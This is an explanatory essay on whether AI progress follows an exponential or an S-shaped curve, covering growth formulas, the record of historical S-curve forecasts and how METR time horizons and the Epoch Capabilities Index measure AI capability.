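# Whether AI growth follows an S-shaped curve, and what that means for how soon its risks become serious

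## Exponential growth, S-curves and the three things that are growing

Many measures of artificial intelligence (AI) have grown for years at a pace that looks exponential, including the computing power that goes into the largest systems and the length of the programming jobs those systems can finish. All such growth must end, and the usual picture is an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly at first, steepens, then levels off towards a ceiling. Researchers and commentators mostly agree on this, but disagree about whether it makes AI less dangerous.

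*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will "quite soon" run into limits of computing power, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, and that these limits lower the risk and give people more time to adapt. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that all growth ends but argues that we cannot tell from this whether AI will stop short of a worrying level. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the data do not support exponential growth of AI capabilities, even over short periods.

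The timing matters because safeguards take time to build. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In a statement carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge". That gap may close without much effort if growth levels off early, but it may not if growth levels off late or at a very high level.

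### The curves and their formulas

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Write N for the growing quantity, t for time and r for the growth rate, and the rule is

dN/dt = rN.

The left-hand side is the speed at which N rises at a given moment, so that speed is always proportional to N. The solution is N = N0 · e^(rt), where N0 is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r. A quantity that takes a year to go from 1 to 2 also takes a year to go from 1,000 to 2,000.

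In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published a correction to this rule for populations whose members compete for food and space:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

K is the ceiling, the level that N approaches and does not exceed. The bracket works as a brake. When N is 1% of K, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is exponential for all practical purposes. At half of K the percentage growth rate has dropped to half of r, and at 90% of K to a tenth of it. The solution is the logistic curve, the standard symmetric S-curve:

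N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))).

Here t0 is the date of the inflection point, when the curve is rising fastest, before it starts to slow. On a logistic curve, N is exactly half the ceiling at t0.

For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and an early doubling time of one year at first tracks an exponential curve that doubles every year, then levels off while the exponential curve keeps doubling.

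| Years from the inflection point | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| −5 | 31 | 30 |
| −3 | 125 | 111 |
| −1 | 500 | 333 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| +1 | 2,000 | 667 |
| +3 | 8,000 | 889 |
| +5 | 32,000 | 970 |

Seven years before the inflection point, the two curves differ by less than 1%, so early data are of little help in estimating the ceiling. At the inflection point, an exponential forecast would be too high by a factor of two, a modest error equal to one year's growth. Five years later, it would be too high by a factor of 33. The logistic curve climbs from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in a little over six of the early doubling times, so the slowdown is short compared with the growth that came before it.

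In superexponential growth, the doubling time shortens as growth proceeds. The textbook case is hyperbolic growth, dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and N reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing real does that, so superexponential growth must eventually slow too. For example, some mathematical models fit world population with a hyperbola until the early 1970s, after which its growth slowed. The usual reason to expect superexponential growth in AI is that AI systems may speed up the development of their successors.

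How these curves look depends on the chart's scale. On an ordinary chart, where equal distances mean equal amounts, exponential growth stays near the bottom for a long time and then rises steeply. A logistic curve bends upward in the same way in its first half, is nearly straight in the middle, and flattens only in its last part. Superexponential growth is even steeper than exponential growth, but few people could tell them apart by eye.

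Exponential, superexponential and logistic growth are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances mean equal multiples. Exponential growth is a straight line, and superexponential growth bends upward. Logistic growth starts out almost straight, then levels off at its ceiling, K. It doesn't form an S, and its inflection point isn't visible, because the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning. On a logarithmic chart of AI progress, the sign of a slowdown is therefore a line that becomes less steep.

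Real S-curves don't have to be symmetric either. The Gompertz curve, which an English actuary devised in 1825 to describe human mortality, rises fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then approaches the ceiling slowly.

### Capability, inputs and deployment

N can stand for anything that grows, and much of the confusion about AI and S-curves comes from using it for several things at once.

Most leading AI systems are built on a large language model, a neural network that its developers train on text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. A model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but the number of possible words is finite, so it can give each one a probability, as Yann LeCun explains in a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). In further training, people rate the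 model's answers, and the developers' software adjusts the settings so that highly rated answers become more likely. If the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can check it instead.

Training compute is the total calculation this process uses. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a faulty program replies with advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The debate about risk has come to centre on agents because their mistakes and misuse take the form of actions, and a person may not check each one.

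Capability is what AI systems can do. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), says that at the start of 2026 coding agents could reliably do some jobs that take a human programmer about thirty minutes, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. It also calls performance "jagged", because leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Capability therefore has no natural unit, so researchers have had to construct measures of it. The two most important are the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many tests.

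Inputs are the resources people put into AI, such as compute, electricity, money, data and researchers' time, and they are easier to count. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes the same expert report, computing power has grown exponentially since 2012, and capabilities have improved through a combination of compute, better algorithms, and larger, better datasets.

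Deployment is how widely people and organisations use the systems, and for what. It has the clearest limit of the three, because the number of people, firms and tasks is limited. It can also lag far behind the other two. *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that AI currently raises economy-wide productivity by 0.1% a year. In the same document, the bank called AI bigger than electricity and the internet combined.

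The bank's arithmetic shows how AI capabilities can rise steeply in the laboratory while economic statistics stay flat. AI can transform about 20% of workplace tasks, but at today's prices automation is worth the cost for only 23% of those. It then saves about 27% of the labour cost, and labour makes up about half of all costs. Multiplying these figures gives a potential productivity gain of roughly 0.6% (Lichtenberg gives 0.66%), before delays inside organisations reduce it further. Only the 20% describes capability. The 23% depends on prices, and the gap between 0.66% and 0.1% is mostly due to how firms work. The productivity figure reflects the effects of deployment but doesn't measure deployment itself.

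Mistakes also run in the other direction. If spending on AI levelled off next year, capability could keep rising for a while, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Capability can also seem to grow rapidly partly because inputs are growing. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a critical essay published on Substack, suggests that exponential growth in the length of tasks may partly reflect people letting the systems run for longer, in which case a chart of capability partly measures inputs. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to settle, because by the essay's own account longer runs help only once a model makes few enough errors, which is itself a capability.

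### What "all exponentials become sigmoids" leaves open

Exponential growth eventually slows because it depends on something finite. An epidemic spreads exponentially while nearly everyone is still susceptible, then slows as it runs out of people to infect. Anyone who models growth as exponential therefore knows in advance that the model will fail, but can't tell from the model when. A logistic curve may be wrong too, but using one means predicting a ceiling and a date that others can check. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a post and discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes roughly this case. The post complains of charts seen every week that are only half a model, because they include no theory of how the growth might end.

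This seems right as a criticism of careless charts, but it is nearly empty as a forecast because it fixes neither the ceiling, K, nor the midpoint, t0. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that it matters a great deal whether the ceiling is 1 or 10^100. Another notes that people who sketch an S-curve tend to place the present at the halfway point, when it could as easily be at the 1% mark. A quantity halfway up a logistic curve can only double, while one at the 1% mark can grow a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings.

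The risk depends on how high the ceiling is compared with the level that worries people. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* imagines a chart of AI capability with a line across it marked "High". The slogan is reassuring only if the curve flattens below that line, and the slogan doesn't imply that it will. Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some frightening level should explain why, ideally with a model of what will stop it. That is fair, but the other side needs a reason too, because extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart up to "High" assumes that the ceiling, K, is above that level.

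It is also unclear whether the ceiling would apply to one method or to AI as a whole. Alexander's second example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each reached its own limit and a better design replaced it, until nobody had enough reason to build the next one. LeCun's view of AI is similar. In the conversation with Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but that enlarging today's systems will not get them there and the field first needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. In the formulas, this would mean a low K for the present method and a much higher K for AI as a whole. Even if he is right, the pause between the two could last a year or thirty.

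Some of the people who talk most about exponential AI progress accept that it will level off. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School management professor and widely read commentator on AI, once posted a claim of exponential improvement "everywhere" with an asterisk, explaining that "technically" he meant logistic improvement. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* reports the remark and objects that the difference matters, because exponential growth implies ever larger gains, while logistic growth implies gains that eventually shrink, then a plateau. Mollick was still using the word in June 2026, when a post in his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, had the subtitle "How work changes along the exponential".

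Whether it is misleading to call AI growth "exponential" depends on where AI is on the S-curve. Far below the ceiling, an exponential and an S-curve give the same forecast for the next few years. Near the inflection point, the forecasts quickly diverge. Mollick seems to recognize this. Lichtenberg reports that he told corporate leaders in May 2026 that the most important questions are how long the exponential continues, when it eases off and how sharply.

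One participant in the LessWrong discussion has bet Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, $250 that the length of the tasks AI can do will grow much more slowly than exponentially. He expects the S-curve to level off soon. He says he bases this on a list of specific reasons why progress on these tasks should slow, not on fitting a curve to the data.

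## Why early growth does not show where it will level off

The bettor was sensible not to rely on a fitted curve, because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

### The missing ceiling

Take the logistic curve, N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))), at a time well before the inflection point, t0. The term e^(−r(t − t0)) is then very large, the 1 next to it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

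N ≈ K · e^(−r·t0) · e^(rt).

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection time t0 is approximately exponential, growing at rate r from a starting value of K · e^(−r·t0). Early measurements are enough to estimate the rate and the starting value, but not K and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point can give the same starting value. For a ceiling ten times as high, the inflection point only has to be ln(10)/r later, or about 3.3 doubling times.

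The logistic curve does fall slightly below the exponential curve from the beginning. If E is the exponential that it follows at first, a little algebra gives

(E − N)/E = N/K.

The percentage shortfall from the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached, so a quantity at 3% of its ceiling is 3% below the exponential.

For example, suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles every four months.

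| Months | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 28 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 52 | 8,192 | 891 | 4,503 |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve is 3% below exponential growth after 20 months, 11% below after 28, and 51% below after 40, when it has just passed its inflection point. Raising the ceiling to 10,000 moves the inflection point from month 40 to month 53.

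A forecaster needs fairly accurate measurements to see the 11% gap at month 28. Counts of solar panels show how much measurements can differ, even for physical objects that people buy and install. For 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 605 gigawatts (GW) of new panels, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) gives 664 GW, and IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from a research programme linked to the IEA, gives about 698 GW. The highest count is 15% above the lowest. A constant 15% overcount would not matter here, because it would leave the growth rate unchanged, but an error that varies from one measurement to the next would distort it. AI capability is surely harder to measure than solar panels.

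The gap is also smaller than 11% in practice, because the forecaster doesn't know the true growth rate. An exponential that doubles every 4.1 months instead of every 4 matches the logistic curve at the start and at month 28, and differs from it by less than 6% in between.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, used artificial data to test whether early growth reveals a logistic curve's ceiling. They sampled a curve with a ceiling of 1 at five moments before its inflection point, added random errors of about 0.05, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, their estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are weak evidence of accuracy because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, and random guesses from that range would also average 1. They also warn that the estimate from any single trial is far more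 uncertain than the average. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that a fit to data from before the inflection point may fail completely or give very wide error ranges.

If forecasters knew that growth was logistic, enough good data would eventually show where it will level off, but usually they don't know this. The term that slows logistic growth, 1 − N/K, has a weak effect from the start, while other limits may have no effect until later. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and only then slows. Versions of it with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest begins to bend, so even perfect measurements before then couldn't tell them apart. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a new technology whose first users are enthusiasts. If the cautious majority behaves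 differently, early sales are no guide to the eventual total.

Even a visible slowdown doesn't settle whether growth will level off. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when growth was already slowing under lockdown. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring active cases to a peak and a 74% chance that exponential growth would resume at a lower rate. Cases did peak around 18 April, possibly because Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. When the researchers fitted the model to error-free artificial data, they still could not tell for certain whether cases would peak. On a logarithmic chart of AI progress, then, a line that becomes less steep may be approaching a ceiling or settling into slower exponential growth.

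S-curves fitted before the inflection point also tend to put the ceiling too low. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Estimated ceilings tend to be about twice the current level, as if the present were the halfway point. Sandberg and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound.

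### The record of S-curve forecasts

One of the oldest and best S-curve forecasts comes from *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (Pearl and Reed, 1920), which fitted a logistic curve to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve levels off at 197 million people. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) checked it against three later censuses and fitted a second curve to all the data up to 1940. The later counts in this table come from Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*.

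| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | 1940 curve (millions) | Census count (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The first curve stayed within 4% of the actual population for 40 years after its last data point. Pearl and Reed were right that growth would slow. If they had assumed that the previous decade's growth of 21% would continue, they would have forecast 163 million for 1940, which is 24% too high.

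The population passed their predicted ceiling before 1970. Their formula places the inflection point in 1914, four years after the last census they used, as the work of Sandberg and colleagues would lead one to expect. The 1940 curve, which used more data, had a lower ceiling of 184 million and made worse forecasts. A logistic curve that Texas A&M fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million, but it starts at 7.8 million people in 1790, about twice the actual number, so there is little reason to trust its ceiling either.

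Pearl and colleagues said the curve would hold only if the conditions of growth didn't change seriously, and they declined to say which of their two curves would do better in 1950. Even for 2000, though, the 1920 curve is more accurate than the exponential. The curve is 34% too low, while exponential growth of 21% a decade would have produced 512 million people, 82% too many.

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters predicting the end of growth too early, though the growth was in deployment rather than capability. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* noted that annual installations had grown by 27% a year for five years, reaching 97 GW in 2017. The IEA doubted that this would continue, because the combined policy goals of the US, the EU, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. Without more ambitious policies, it said, the annual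 market might stagnate or decline. In the main scenario of its World Energy Outlook for 2018, installations fell to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

Growth of 27% a year from 97 GW gives 656 GW in 2025. The three counts for that year range from 605 to 698 GW, so the simple exponential was about right. The actual figure was more than six times the level at which the IEA expected growth to stop.

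The IEA says its scenarios aren't forecasts, according to a critic in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). Its main scenario shows what happens if governments roughly maintain their present policies. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the scenario shows annual installations staying flat. Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook* that panel costs have fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Installing around 100 GW a year for two decades would make panels much cheaper, so it is odd to assume that demand wouldn't rise. The IEA's more ambitious scenarios were also too low. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, write in pv magazine that installations in the 2022 net-zero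 scenario peaked at 657 GW a year, in 2040. Two of the three counts of installations in 2025 already exceed that.

Solar growth may now be levelling off. By the IEA's count, installations rose by only 12% in 2025, and SolarPower Europe expects them to fall by 8% in 2026, mainly because of policy changes in China. That would be the first contraction in more than 20 years. If growth is levelling off, the IEA was right that government policy could slow it, but expected the slowdown about eight years too early.

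In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the solar projections as premature predictions that a trend would level off, along with a Wharton team's curve for AI task lengths and the United Nations' birth-rate projections. He says UN forecasters repeatedly expected steady declines in countries' birth rates to ease, but the declines continued. He thinks the decline may finally have stopped in South Korea last year, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. Sandberg and colleagues give oil production as another example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production was still rising when Sandberg's team wrote in 2021.

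The airspeed record leveled off at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander argues that a smart engineer and a smart economist could have foreseen this, but he doesn't name anyone who did.

The clearest forecasting successes come from epidemics, mostly over short periods. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that on 10 April 2022 its forecasters correctly predicted that new infections would turn down on 13 April, only three days later. This is the forecasters' own account. More often the turn becomes clear only afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, found that the turning points could have been detected 5 to 10 days after they happened. Estimates of the total improve quickly after the turn. A fit to the Toronto data up to 25 May, one day after the last turning point, gave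 a final total of 223 cases, and by 6 June the estimate had settled at 249. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports the same pattern for Zika in Brazil, where the estimated final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

These cases don't show how often S-curve forecasts fail. Alexander chose his examples because the forecasts failed, and successful forecasts are less interesting to read about.

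### Expecting a trend to last as long again

If curve fitting can't predict when a trend will end, the trend's age may still help. Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for people who don't understand what drives a trend. The rule is that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives the example of walking past a geyser and reading on a sign that it last erupted ten minutes ago. With no other information, it is reasonable to guess that it will erupt again in another ten minutes. If it had last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

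The rule follows from the single assumption that today is a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend has lasted *a* years, it will last at least *s* more years only if that fraction is at most *a*/(*a* + *s*), which has probability *a*/(*a* + *s*).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so a is 7. The trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The chance of lasting at least s more years falls to one half when s is 7, so the median is seven more years. Alexander writes "on average, another seven years", but the mean is infinite under this assumption because the chance of a very long continuation shrinks too slowly.

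The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Someone who thinks the present rapid phase began in 2024 gets a very different answer.

| Trend dated from | Median time left | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
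| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

The rows also differ in which trend would end. If growth sped up in 2024, the end of that faster phase could mean a return to the earlier pace, without growth nearing a ceiling. The rule doesn't predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or by speeding up.

It is also not obvious that the rule should apply to time. Sandberg and colleagues consider a similar rule for the level, under which the best guess for an unknown ceiling is twice the current value, leaving room for one more doubling. Seven more years at the four-month doubling time of the earlier example would be 21 doublings, or growth by a factor of about two million. The two forecasts are very far apart, although both start from complete ignorance. Sandberg and colleagues have good reason to distrust the rule for levels, because an S-curve is near the bottom or the top most of the time and only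 briefly near the middle. They accept the rule for the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known, but urge caution.

The main reply to Lindy's Law is that people know something about AI. If they know what drives its growth, they should use that knowledge instead of the trend's age. Suppose growth depends on an input, and builders have already ordered enough of it for three more years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then well below 22%, whether it is two years old or seven. If the input is about to run out, the chance is well above 22%. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to predict it. He says forecasters who study AI this way expect the current rate of scaling to last another few years, and he offers Lindy's Law as a default for people who don't trust them.

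In an epidemic, for example, the size of the population is an upper limit on infections from the first day. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, the simplest model predicts that the disease stops spreading freely once two-thirds of people have had it. The ceiling can therefore be estimated before growth slows, although Sandberg and colleagues note that early estimates of how fast a new disease spreads are very uncertain.

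A model of causes can also forecast worse than simple extrapolation. The IEA developed a large simulation of energy markets over more than 20 years, but extending the past exponential trend would have given more accurate forecasts. The simulation gave a great deal of weight to policy and apparently too little to falling costs. For AI, people can count chips, power and money and estimate how long each can keep growing, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much capability is left to gain.

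## How the choice of measure shapes the curve

Researchers don't agree on how to measure the capability AI has already gained. They use several scales, and the same steady progress can look like an S-curve, a straight line or an exponential depending on the scale.

### The same progress on different scales

Suppose the ability of the best AI system rises by one unit a year, and every task has a difficulty on the same scale. A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7. With a for ability and d for difficulty,

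chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d))).

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Suppose also that one-minute tasks have difficulty 0, and that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty.

| Year | Ability | Score on a test of difficulty 4 | Score on a test of difficulty 8 | Time horizon at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.03% | 1 minute |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 4 minutes |
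| 4 | 4 | 50% | 2% | 16 minutes |
| 6 | 6 | 88% | 12% | 64 minutes |
| 8 | 8 | 98% | 50% | 256 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 99.8% | 88% | 1,024 minutes |

Someone who looked only at the easier test would see AI progress speed up around year 2 and level off after year 6. Between years 8 and 10, the score on that test rises by less than two points, while the time horizon quadruples. On the harder test, the score has barely begun to rise by year 4.

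Scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers compare their systems, level off in this way. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that its September 2026 model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unfamiliar rules. Neither score can rise much further, however capable the next model is, because the maximum is 100%.

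Whether a benchmark appears saturated can depend on the software set-up used to run the model. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 recorded a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in one set-up and 62.7% in the foundation's standard one. The first score is at the ceiling of the curve, while the second is only a little past its steepest part.

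### How METR measures the time horizon

The time horizon has no such built-in maximum. It comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method's five steps.

1. METR writes a set of tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The current set has 228, mostly from software engineering.
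2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.
3. An AI system attempts each task on its own, usually several times.
4. METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. If p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes, the curve is ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t).
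5. METR finds the length at which this curve crosses 50% and plots it against the system's release date.

The left-hand side of the formula is the logarithm of the odds of success. It equals α for a one-minute task and falls by β each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, with α = 4 and β = 0.5, a system succeeds at 98% of one-minute tasks and half of 256-minute tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 37 minutes.

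The fit does not use release dates, so the exponential trend comes from the data, as Nguyen and Fithian note. The trend also matches the table above. If α rises steadily while β stays the same, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

METR's estimates have risen as follows since GPT-4.

| System | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
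| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to the chart) | roughly 16 hours |

Most of these figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 is METR's original estimate, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figure for Anthropic's Mythos Preview comes from the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

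The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. METR's original estimate was about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17, so the choice of starting date changes a one-year forecast almost fivefold.

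In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of growth at the 89-day rate, so the correction made little difference to the overall trend.

### Why the horizon can become infinite

An AI system that could do whatever skilled people can, however long the work took them, would succeed more than half the time at every task length. Its success curve would never cross 50%, so its time horizon would be infinite. Nguyen and Fithian have to assume that success always falls as tasks get longer, because otherwise the horizon may not exist.

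If AI is to reach that point on a definite date, its horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. In the formula, this would happen if α were again 4 and β fell from 0.5 by 0.1 a year, meaning that longer tasks gradually lost their extra difficulty. Over three years, the horizon would go from about 4 hours to 17 hours, then 172 hours, then more than 17,000 hours, which is over eight years of full-time work. Two years later, β would reach zero and the horizon would be infinite. Success on one-minute tasks would stay at 98% throughout.

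Even with an infinite horizon, this system would fail at 2% of tasks of every length, and its ability could be levelling off while the line on METR's chart went vertical. If ability levelled off below human performance on long tasks, the horizon would level off too. A sharp upward bend in the chart would therefore be important news about long tasks, but the underlying ability could still follow an S-curve.

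### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures something closer to the ability column in the table. Epoch AI's software estimates an ability for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty and how sharply scores rise as ability increases. It fits these values together to reproduce all the published scores as closely as possible.

The index links old benchmarks to new ones through models that have been scored on some of the same tests. In the table, one system scores 50% on the easier test and 2% on the harder one, which gives it an ability of 4. Another scores 98% and 50%, which gives it an ability of 8. The index can keep rising after scores on the easier test approach 100%, as long as a harder test exists.

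The ECI's units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer, so a rise of 10% has no meaning. A steady rise in points means that a model's odds of success on a task of fixed difficulty grow by the same factor every year. A straight line on the ECI and METR's exponential can describe the same progress, though people sometimes contrast them as if one had to be wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate each system's ability on an arbitrary scale, then stretched that scale to fit METR's chart. The abilities lined up almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). They also point out that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to anything outside the tests, such as human working time, but that this makes the result harder to interpret.

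The recent index data show no sign of levelling off. Epoch AI estimates growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using an internal version, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Google's own index, built from 92 tests, has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference isn't statistically significant, according to the same site's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). METR estimates a larger increase for Anthropic, to about twice the earlier pace on the ECI when unreleased models are counted, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

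Some measures of AI progress rise unevenly. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict unseen text, measured before the later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at this than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that later models, up to GPT-6.2, improved greatly. Yet between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

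Mowshowitz explains the shape by arguing that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training, which the text-prediction figures leave out. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects the shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Anyone relying on this measure in 2025 could easily have concluded that AI had reached its limit.

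### How far to trust the horizon

METR's chart is least reliable at the top, where it matters most for the S-curve question. METR estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it completes, and it has few long enough for the strongest systems. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and the longest take about 30 hours.

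The range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is nearly four doublings, or about eleven months of growth at one doubling every 89 days. Lee reports that David Rein of METR insisted the group means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, according to its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce ends with Mythos Preview in May. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could write tasks long enough to measure the best systems through the end of 2026. The staff member also wrote that agents had already done some very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such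 as writing a web browser.

Although the time horizon scale has no maximum, the measure can still saturate because the tasks in METR's set only go up to a certain length. If METR publishes no higher values for a while, the reason may only be that it has run out of longer tasks.

**The human times.** METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no usable human time for them, for example when too few people succeeded. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also criticizes the human sample as very small and biased towards METR's peers. As with the solar counts, a constant percentage error in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grew with task length would change it. METR probably has the fewest good human times for its hardest tasks.

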